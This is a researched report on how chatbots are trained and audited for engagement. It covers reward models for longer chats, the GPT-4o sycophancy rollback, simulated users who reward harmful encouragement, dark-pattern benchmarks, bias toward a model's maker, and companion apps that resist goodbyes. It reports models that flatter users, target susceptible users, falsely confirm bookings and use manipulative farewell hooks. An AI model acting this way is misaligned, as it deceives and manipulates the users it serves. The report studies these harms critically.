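Rewarding usage can have a similar effect. In this invented example, a user asks for help with an email to a landlord. Reply A contains a finished draft. It gives the user a benefit of 10 and leads to 1 further message, a thank-you. Reply B contains most of a draft and offers to reveal a phrase that landlords find hard to ignore. It gives a benefit of 9 over the whole conversation and leads to 4 further messages. The company sets the reward equal to benefit plus w times the number of further messages:

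- Reply A scores 10 + w.
- Reply B scores 9 + 4w.

Reply A scores 10 + w and reply B scores 9 + 4w, so B scores higher once w exceeds 1/3. If w is 0.2, A scores 10.2 and B scores 9.8. If w is 0.5, B scores 11 and A scores 10.5, so training will favour B even though it serves the user slightly worse and takes longer.

Reply B is still decent, and someone who saw it alone might call it helpful. Nobody at the company had to write it or even know why it wins. The example also favours the company by assuming it can measure benefit. In practice the company has only ratings, and if the raters can't tell a 9 from a 10, any weight above zero is enough for B to win.

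### Rewarding longer chats

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, openly rewarded continued conversation. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would keep writing after a given reply. They labelled replies automatically from the chat logs, counting the last reply or two before a user left as failures and the earlier ones as successes. The chatbot, a six-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels, then drafted four replies each time and sent the one with the highest score.

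The best version of this system lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% in live A/B tests against the same chatbot without a reward model. A separate 30-day test compared three reward models, including one that predicted whether users would press the "retry" button to get a different reply.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
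|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not press "retry" | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30% rise would take retention from, say, 10% of users to 13%. Irvine and colleagues give margins of error of about 4.5 points on each retention figure, so the gap between 12% and 25% is probably real, but the gap between 25% and 30% is less certain.

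The reward that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at bringing users back. Chai's users apparently returned more for replies they didn't need to regenerate than for replies that kept them typing. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who stay longer are enjoying themselves. They measured conversation length, retries, star ratings and retention, which can't be used to tell a gripping story from a series of cliffhangers that users later regret.

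Meta has since used a far more elaborate process for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the underlying model and states that the goal was to improve engagement. Meta measured engagement "breadth", roughly the share of days on which users engaged, and "depth", the total engagement of those who engaged at all. It released eight of the generations to the public between July 2024 and April 2025 and tested each in a week-long A/B test. Seven of the eight raised both measures, by as much as 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

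Most of the reward came from paid annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or write again within ten minutes, but used those predictions only to help choose training examples, because Nie and colleagues judged them too easy to exploit as a direct reward. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when thanks and flattery are common. They also tended to give it to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the thumbs-up model scored long answers above clarifying questions.

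The twelfth generation shows that such training can reduce the engagement it is meant to increase. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' prompts, well above the usual 50–65%. Yet engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the live test, and the model had started to overuse emojis. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. It caught this failure because engagement fell, so a version that held people's attention while serving them worse would have passed the same test.

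Some of the changes that accompanied rising engagement were plainly good for users. Between the second and eighth generations, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Needless refusals and lecturing also declined over the whole project. People may well have talked to these characters more because they had become better to talk to. Some other abilities got worse, though. The seventh generation scored 50.5% on a hard mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the model Meta had started from. Nie and colleagues report no measure of whether users were glad they had spent the extra time.

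Chat logs suggest which replies a chatbot might learn to favour if it were rewarded for keeping users talking. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined heavy users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. Conversations also tended to run longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are only correlations, and people who want a romance may talk longer whatever the chatbot writes. But if these kinds of chatbot messages cause even part of the difference, a reward for keeping users talking will favour them.

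### When approval shortens the conversation

Training on approval does not always keep people talking. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues, a different team at Meta, trained a general-purpose assistant partly on "love" reactions, the hearts that users attach to about one reply in a thousand. The team trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions in a live A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each.

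With a small weight on hearts in training, the share of replies that received one rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. With a weight three times as large, the share rose by 28% and the score fell by 16%. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The increase in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

Training also produced more replies that would end a conversation. Users often give a heart as they sign off, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, and replies from both trained versions contained about half as many follow-up questions as the original's. In one case, the assistant responded to a greeting with a message that it had been nice chatting. In others, it responded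 to gibberish with repeated farewells.

This is good evidence that training on approval doesn't always make a chatbot clingy. The behaviour it encourages depends on when and why people click. But a chatbot that says goodbye too early can still be commercially useful. Han and colleagues found that users who gave hearts more often on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A ten-percentage-point rise in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. This doesn't establish that earning more hearts brings people back, but it is why the team chose hearts to train on.

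### Users who reward harmful replies

The studies at Chai and Meta report averages over large groups. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a few users reward replies that are bad for them. The researchers took a small Meta model that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models simulating users.

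The researchers built four kinds of conversation. In one, a user confided an urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded the assistant for encouraging it. In another, the assistant's booking tool failed out of the user's sight, and the user gave bad ratings when told about the error. The other two involved advice about risky choices and questions about politics. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use, reporting bookings that did not exist and endorsing extreme political views.

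In the more important experiment, as few as 2% of users in the therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The trained model gave sound advice to nearly everyone and harmful encouragement to the 2%, whom it identified from cues in the conversation. Treating the two groups differently earned it the most reward from both. The descriptions of the susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or overdependent, but the result held without those hints.

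An auditor who posed as an ordinary user would have found nothing wrong with this model. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed little or no change. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data, though they improved scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of their trips.

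The experiment had no human participants and depends on the assumption that some people would give such ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting was unrealistic, and they tested no model larger than 27 billion parameters. They also tried rewarding results over as many as ten turns. That training was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two turns, so the study doesn't confirm the fear that rewarding results over a long conversation is especially dangerous.

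Later work supports parts of this account. Shapira and colleagues explain why training amplifies whatever the ratings favour, and Han and colleagues saw a live product exploit its users' ratings, although the only result was that it said goodbye too often. The evidence that chatbots target susceptible users still comes from simulations. Meta's live tests neither confirm nor rule out such targeting, because they report results for all users or for broad uses such as role-play, and a change confined to 2% of people could easily go unnoticed in those figures.

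### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training on user approval went publicly wrong at OpenAI in April 2025, with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company had released five major updates to the model over the preceding year. The April update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

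OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

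In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI judged that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, and in some cases the memory feature increased the sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed the changes one at a time. The thumbs-up signal is therefore a likely contributor, but it has not been shown to be the sole cause.

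Several checks before release missed the problem:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness looked good.
- Safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes topics such as suicide.
- The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it.
- OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among those that a model had to go through before release, although its own written standards discouraged the behaviour.

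The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded well, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied largely on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI quickly reduced the problem by changing the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics were good. It also promised to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small changes, along with their known limitations.

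### Usage targets at OpenAI

In its account, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but does not say how much they counted in April 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by that April, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. Several versions of the update reached live testing. Users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day, according to four employees.

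The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users too much. According to the reporters, OpenAI gave more weight to HH's performance figures. GG, the version OpenAI restored after the rollback, also had the problem. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them.

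Choosing among finished models in this way resembles best-of-N selection, with whole models in place of single replies. In the invented landlord example, a company could set w to zero in training, build two versions, and release the one whose users come back more. Usage would still influence the replies through that choice. A company's statement that it does not train on engagement, even if true, therefore doesn't rule out this influence.

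User preferences had shaped GPT-4o before April as well. A Wall Street Journal report of December 2025, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, describes "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they were popular with users. Engineers kept using the signals despite warnings from some staff. A person who worked on the model called the resulting rise in daily users "a ‘wow’ bump", according to a passage of the Journal's reporting reposted by Low (2025).

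OpenAI told the Times that it wants "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, repeated the company's argument that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. But HH also did well on the measure of whether users came back each day.

The pressure to grow continued after the rollback. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less, and some of them complained that it was cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. In December Altman called for better speed, reliability and personalisation in a "code red" memo, as the Associated Press reported in Newsday. ChatGPT still missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025,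 and keeping subscribers remained difficult, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

These accounts describe OpenAI training ChatGPT on ratings and preferences, considering return rates when choosing between versions, and setting company-wide targets for daily users. None describes OpenAI rewarding ChatGPT for time spent or messages sent. A target of 5% more daily users could lead to faster answers as easily as to more flattery. Chai and Meta stated in writing that engagement was the aim. For any other product, outsiders would need to see the reward signals and release criteria to know whether it was.

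At OpenAI, at least, the evidence suggests that sycophancy was a harmful but unintended result of training. The company had identified it as something to avoid, but still trained a sycophantic model and released it despite its own testers' doubts.

Some users still preferred GPT-4o when OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model on 13 February. By then, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day, according to Fortune (2026). Some objected that its successor, GPT-5.2, lacked the same rapport, and one wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved.

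## Audits of chatbots and the experiments on farewell messages

Outsiders can rarely find out what a company rewarded in training, but they can read what its chatbot writes. In an audit, researchers send prewritten messages to a model or an app and code the replies, or sort them by written criteria, such as whether the chatbot claims to have feelings. The result is usually the percentage of replies that meet a criterion. Researchers don't need the company's cooperation to run an audit, and others can repeat it when the model changes.

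The percentage depends heavily on which messages the researchers send. Suppose a model claims to be a person in 80% of its replies to users who ask it to be their friend, and never otherwise. If one message in 200 asks for friendship, the claim appears in 0.4% of its everyday replies. Researchers who sent only such requests would report 80%, which would be correct for those requests but a poor guide to what most users see.

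How the messages reach the model also matters. Auditors mostly use the API, which leaves out the instructions and features that a company adds to its own app. But *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how ChatGPT responds to delusional and conspiratorial thinking, covered both the API and the chat interface in its 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

### DarkBench and its successors

A benchmark is an audit with fixed questions that others can rerun. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *DarkBench*, an early benchmark for dark patterns in chatbots. They described six patterns, wrote example prompts by hand and had language models generate more, until they had 660. They gave each prompt once to each of 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Google. Three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) then judged all 9,240 replies, and human experts reviewed the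 results.

| Pattern | What the judges looked for | Average across models |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | A summary or rewrite changes the meaning of the user's text | 79% |
| User retention | The chatbot tries to build a friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | The chatbot produces misinformation or advice on committing a crime | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | The chatbot presents itself as a person | 35% |
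| Brand bias | The chatbot favours its maker's products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | The chatbot is even slightly dishonest in order to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

Dark patterns appeared in 48% of replies on average, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the scores don't describe current ones.

For the "user retention" category, the judges looked for displays of friendship, and nobody checked whether users stayed. In one prompt, the user asks whether the chatbot could talk to them every day. A model that answers like a devoted friend does badly on that prompt, even if real users would find the answer cloying and leave.

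Kran and colleagues also designed the prompts to draw the patterns out. The 77% figure therefore shows that models readily act like friends when users invite it, but not how often they do so uninvited. The overall average includes harmful generation, which is a safety failure but often not a dark pattern, since a user who asks for help with a crime usually wants that help.

Comparisons between models are more informative, because every model received the same prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made friendly overtures in 41% of its replies to the retention prompts, compared with 97% for Llama 3 70B. Models from the same company tended to score alike. Kran and colleagues attribute this to shared training data and methods, and suggest that a company's attitude to safety may also matter. The judges were not entirely neutral, since all three were among the models tested, and the Gemini judge found less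 brand bias in Gemini models than the other two judges did.

A score also applies to only one version of a model. Kran and colleagues found sycophancy in only 16% of GPT-4o's replies to the relevant prompts, but they tested a version from before the April 2025 update, which OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users.

*DarkBench+*, a 2026 successor to DarkBench by Liu, Jing and colleagues, has 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English and ten categories, two of them only for models that show their reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three models voted on whether each reply contained a dark pattern, and human experts checked a sample. The average rate of dark patterns was 28.2% in Chinese and 28.9% in English. In English, Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, at 12%, and Google's open model Gemma 3 27B had the highest, at 44%.

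The fall from 48% to about 28% isn't good evidence of progress, because the prompts, categories and judges all changed. Liu and colleagues also left out replies in which a model refused on safety grounds. The rate for user retention hardly fell, at 72% in Chinese and 75% in English, but the rate for posing as a person was only 2–4%, compared with 35% in the original benchmark. Newer models may have stopped claiming to be human while still offering to be friends, or the new judges may have applied a different threshold.

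Both benchmarks use invented prompts. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead started from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They looked for small talk in which ChatGPT's first reply broke one of ten rules they drew up with advice from psychologists and people who work on user safety. The rules forbid unsolicited flattery, invented hobbies and "engagement hooks", which are tactics that prolong the chat, encourage return visits or foster dependence beyond what the user asked for.

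Such replies were hard to find. Several rounds of filtering reduced about 1.4 million English messages to 1,047 candidates, and removing near-duplicates and mislabelled messages left 322. These counts don't give a true rate, because the first filter was a small model that probably missed many cases and the search covered only small talk. But Huang and colleagues also describe natural violations as sparse. To get enough material, they added 647 messages that language models had rewritten to make a violation more likely. Seven annotators could not tell the rewritten messages from real ones.

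The benchmark covers 26 models, four of them released in September 2026. xAI's models improved most, from violations in 67.3% of checks for Grok-3 to 13.8% for Grok-4.7, the lowest rate of any model. Three Claude Opus models released between February and September 2026 stayed close to 30%, and the open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed around 60%. Giving models more time to reason before replying did not reduce violations.

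The questions became public in May 2026, so a company could have trained its later models to pass them. But Grok-4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra also had the two lowest rates on 229 longer conversations that Huang and colleagues had kept private, so their improvement goes beyond the published questions. Rates across the models were higher in these longer conversations, which is especially worrying for companion chatbots because people talk to them at length.

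The 13.8% violation rate still doesn't describe everyday use, because every check is one that at least one of three older models had failed. The rules also cover much more than manipulation. For example, a chatbot breaks one by writing "we" as if it were human, which would be wrong under few of the ethical tests discussed earlier. The most common failures were more serious. Models failed to say that they were AI in 63% of the checks where a user seemed to be treating them as a person. They offered themselves as a substitute for human company at the same rate.

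These benchmarks all use models to judge other models. Huang and colleagues found that the ranking hardly changed when a different company's model did the judging, so favouritism is unlikely to explain it. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a broader check, in which human experts rate the scenarios, the simulated conversations and the judges' verdicts.

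### Whether chatbots go easy on their makers

Some steering cannot be detected from a single reply. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down controversies about the companies that made them. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly from the New York Times and the technology forum Hacker News. They used 25 differently worded requests to get 21 models, three from each company, to discuss the stories, and scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story.

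Finke and Casper measured whether each company's models were more favourable to their maker than to other companies, since a model that is lenient about every company doesn't show bias towards its maker. They found strong evidence of such bias for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI. If the models had been impartial, differences that large would have arisen by chance less than once in 100,000 times. They found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google.

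The effects were modest. On a scale where 0 is impartial and 1 means that a model always defends its maker and always condemns everyone else, xAI's models scored 0.15. Finke and Casper point out that no usable model could get near 1, so 0.15 is larger than it looks. In one answer, which they picked because it was unusually favourable, Claude Opus 4.7 considered a blog post by a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and advised the user to keep the subscription. The advice is still reasonable, and a reader who saw only that answer would have no reason to suspect bias.

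This partiality conflicts with OpenAI's Model Spec, which forbids steering users through selective emphasis, and with Anthropic's constitution, which says that Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help. Finke and Casper leave open whether developers trained the behaviour deliberately, produced it by accident or ended up with models that had developed their own goal. The audit measures only how models discuss news, so it does not show whether the same models also push their makers' products.

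### What people notice

An audit can flag a pattern that no user would mind, or miss one that many would. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) criticise DarkBench for leaving users out. They showed 34 people 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral reply, and asked which reply they preferred, whether anything seemed manipulative and who was responsible.

Participants readily noticed when a chatbot broke a strong social norm, such as by claiming professional authority or turning a conversation sexual. They also noticed commercial bias, prying questions and agreement without reasons. They were much more likely to miss flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or to accept them as normal for a chatbot. People who were concentrating on a task, or who trusted the AI more than their own judgement, missed more.

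Most participants resisted replies they thought deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred some of them as comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants also disagreed about who was to blame, with some naming the company and others the model or the user.

With 34 participants, the study is better at showing which cues people use than how many people use them. Participants also had a neutral reply for comparison, which made the task easier than in real life. Someone using a chatbot sees only one reply and usually isn't looking for manipulation. The patterns that Shi and colleagues found people missing are therefore probably even harder to spot in ordinary use.

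### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Researchers need to know what a person wanted beforehand to find out whether a manipulative reply changes what they do. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studies the moment when a user says goodbye. Someone who types "I'm heading off" has stated an intention, and a reply designed to keep them there works against it. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas describes a goodbye as a voluntary signal that a user is about to leave, which companies whose apps make money from engagement will be tempted to exploit.

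The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching past conversations for 60 common expressions, such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". A farewell appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. The figure was also about 12% in an earlier study of loneliness. Farewells were more common among the most involved users. On some platforms, they appeared in more than half of the longest conversations.

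For the audit, GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the companion's next reply. They collected 200 replies from each of six popular apps. Two of the researchers sorted the replies by hand and agreed almost every time.

The share of replies counted as manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish. With 200 replies per app, sampling error is roughly five to seven percentage points either way, so PolyBuzz and Talkie can't be ranked against each other, and neither can Replika and Character.AI. The gap between PolyBuzz and Chai is far too large to be due to chance.

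For the five apps other than Flourish, the counts for each app add up to 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000, an average of 37.4%. Including Flourish, the rate is 31% of 1,200 replies. An earlier version's abstract gave 43%, and articles based on it may still repeat that figure. The latest version, from October 2025, gives 37% in its abstract but still says "nearly half" in its closing discussion. Its abstract also refers to "1,200 real farewells", but the farewells came from a script and only the replies came from the apps.

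The audit defined manipulation broadly enough to include "You're leaving already?" and questions about where the user was going, though friends say both without meaning any harm. For readers who find these mild examples acceptable, the audit is evidence of a smaller problem than 37% suggests. In the harshest type, the companion acts out physically stopping the user from leaving. This type accounted for 50 of the 1,000 replies, or 5%, which is still a lot for such behaviour after four exchanges of small talk.

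Chai's app had the lowest rate of the five, which is surprising because the company's training for longer chats should favour replies that resist a goodbye. This suggests that the rate of such replies is a poor guide to whether a company trains on engagement, but the evidence is weak because Chai may have changed its system since it described that training in 2023.

The audit contains no evidence that any company intended these replies. De Freitas and colleagues say that they could come from training the model for some target, from developers' instructions or from a side effect of fine-tuning. The replies may also simply fit the characters' roles. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous lover will object when someone leaves. A user who picked that character may want it to. This explains Replika's replies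 less well, because Replika presents itself as a single supportive companion and still had a rate of 31%.

The researchers think Flourish's result reflects its purpose. The app focuses on mental health, operates as a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. Flourish shows that a companion app can be built to let users leave when they say goodbye, but one app can't establish that a company's purpose makes the difference.

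### What the replies do to someone who is leaving

In the researchers' Study 2, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. A pop-up then told them to choose one of three farewells and send it. Each participant received one of six randomly assigned replies, either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could then leave by pressing a prominent button or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

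| Type of reply | Jessie's reply in the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Says goodbye and wishes the user a calm day | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Curiosity hook | Wants to say "one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Physical restraint | Grabs the user by the arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
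| Pressure to respond | Complains of not getting an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |

The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics. A sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye, made up 3% of the manipulative replies, and the researchers left it out of the experiment.

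All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one and got them to write more. The curiosity hook had by far the largest effect. It added 3.4 messages to the neutral reply's average of 0.23. That is an increase of more than 14 times, which explains the "14×" in the abstract, and the multiple is so large because the neutral average is close to zero. The hook also kept the average participant in the chat for another 82 seconds.

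Part of this effect arises because Jessie announces one more thing without saying what it is, so the user has to write back to find out. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written again, 50 for each manipulative reply. After the curiosity hook, every participant in the sample showed curiosity, typically by asking what the thing was.

Across the whole sample, about three quarters of participants said again that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely. One participant, whom Jessie had just grabbed by the arm, offered to come back after eight in the evening. But about a third of those in the physical-restraint group reacted negatively, for instance by asking whether Jessie was threatening them. A company's dashboard would count all of these messages as engagement.

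To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked them after the chat how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hook. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, probably because angry participants wrote a quick protest and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between replies, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings.

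The finding about enjoyment comes from questions about whether participants had thought it would be fun or pleasant to go on talking. Their answers are evidence against the defence that people stayed because they expected to enjoy themselves. But nobody asked them whether they were glad afterwards that they had stayed, so the study doesn't settle whether users would endorse the hook on reflection.

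The setting was also unlike ordinary use. Participants were new to Jessie, were being paid, and said goodbye because a pop-up told them to. Real users may be harder to delay because they have a train to catch or a bedtime to keep. On the other hand, participants had already earned their fee and were free to leave, while real users are often fond of their companions and may be easier to delay. The effect outside the laboratory could therefore be smaller or larger. The ten-minute limit also ruled out much longer delays.

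### Longer conversations and the cost to the company

Study 3 tested whether people need to know a companion for a while before a curiosity hook works on them. The researchers gave 1,160 adults, chosen to be representative of the US population, either five or 15 minutes with the companion, followed by either a neutral goodbye or the hook. The hook worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, so people evidently don't need to be attached to a chatbot for it to delay them.

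A difference of ten minutes can't show what happens after months, though. Guilt had no detectable role in Study 2, but De Freitas and colleagues think it might matter more in a close relationship. People with established companions in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reported constant coaxing to continue. De Freitas and colleagues also recommend studying teenagers, since all of their participants were adults.

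Study 3 also suggests that curiosity explains only a small part of the effect. It accounted for about six or seven extra seconds and about 0.3 of a message, whereas the same hook had added 82 seconds and 3.4 messages in Study 2. The questionnaire may have measured curiosity badly, or people may keep listening when someone says they have one more thing to say, whether or not they much care what it is.

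Study 4 examined how these replies might harm a company. Another 1,137 US adults read a short exchange between a user and a companion from a made-up company, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after physical restraint, 70 after emotional neglect and 60 after pressure to respond. Compared with the neutral reply, the other three made people more inclined to speak badly of the app. Physical restraint and emotional neglect also made them more likely to say the company deserved to be sued.

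The curiosity hook had no detectable downside for the company. Intention to leave averaged 43, slightly below the average for the neutral reply, and the ratings for bad publicity and legal blame did not differ reliably either. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. That is slightly too strong. Participants in Study 4 rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they didn't hold it against the company.

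*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a summary of the research by De Freitas (2026), reports that arousing people's curiosity does less to keep them talking when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. If that holds in real apps, warning users about the tactic could weaken it. A warning would probably do less against emotional neglect, because people already recognise that tactic and it still kept them in the chat a little longer.

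Study 4 measured what people said they would do after reading someone else's conversation, and people often keep apps that annoy them. If its results are roughly right, a company that tested different farewell messages and kept the one that held users longest would choose the curiosity hook, and would see no rise in cancellations. The companies behind the audited apps don't seem to have chosen their messages this way, because their apps used "You're leaving already?" and similar lines about twice as often as the hook, although the hook kept people more than twice as long.

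## Experiments on selling through a chatbot

When companies use chatbots to sell things, it matters most whether the sales message is part of the answer. Someone who asks for a good tent and gets an honest answer with an ad beneath it can ignore the ad. If a tent maker has paid for the answer to favour its own tent, the user can't ignore the advertising without ignoring the answer too.

### What companies sell now

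OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October it was offering them in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The company's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes ads as labelled and placed below the answer. A separate system picks the ad, and ChatGPT can't see it unless the user shares it. OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it believes belong to minors, or place them near topics such as health and politics.

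OpenAI's system keeps ads separate from the answer but matches them to what the user is discussing and, if personalisation is on, to past chats and memories. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs the auction between advertisers. Advertisers see only totals, such as views and clicks.

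In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) reviewed the official documentation of other assistants as of May 2026. The table combines their findings with OpenAI's rules and, in the last row, the Replika complaint that Joshi and colleagues cite.

| Product | What the company sells | Does it keep the sales message apart from the answer? |
|---|---|---|
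| ChatGPT | Ads on the Free and Go plans | Yes, below the answer; also beside images while ChatGPT is generating them |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads | Yes, below the answer, though an "ad voice" explains how the ad relates to the chat |
| Google AI Overviews | Search and shopping ads | Less clearly: above, below and, in some markets, within the overview |
| Meta AI | Product suggestions; chats also help target ads in Meta's other apps | Meta discloses no paid placement in the answers |
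| Perplexity | Purchases through product cards | Perplexity says advertisers can't pay to appear in related products |
| Claude | No ads | Anthropic also rules out unrequested product placements |
| Replika | Subscriptions and paid intimacy features | No: the offer to upgrade came as part of the romance |

These are the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders can't easily check them. Qiu and Mei found no company that publicly describes selling ad placements inside the generated text. But *The Next Web* reported in April 2026 that the advertising firm Smartly was helping build a conversational format for ChatGPT, in which the ad is a dialogue. Even with a label, such an ad could be hard to distinguish from the assistant.

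People on ChatGPT's Free plan can refuse ads, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. To turn ads off, they open the settings, find the ad controls, choose to change plan, accept lower limits and confirm. When they later reach a limit, they may see a banner offering to upgrade them or to show ads again. The terms are clear, but turning ads off takes several steps and turning them back on takes one tap. This is a mild case of the asymmetry that Mathur and colleagues describe. It also resembles the subscription traps that consumer regulators pursue, but is milder.

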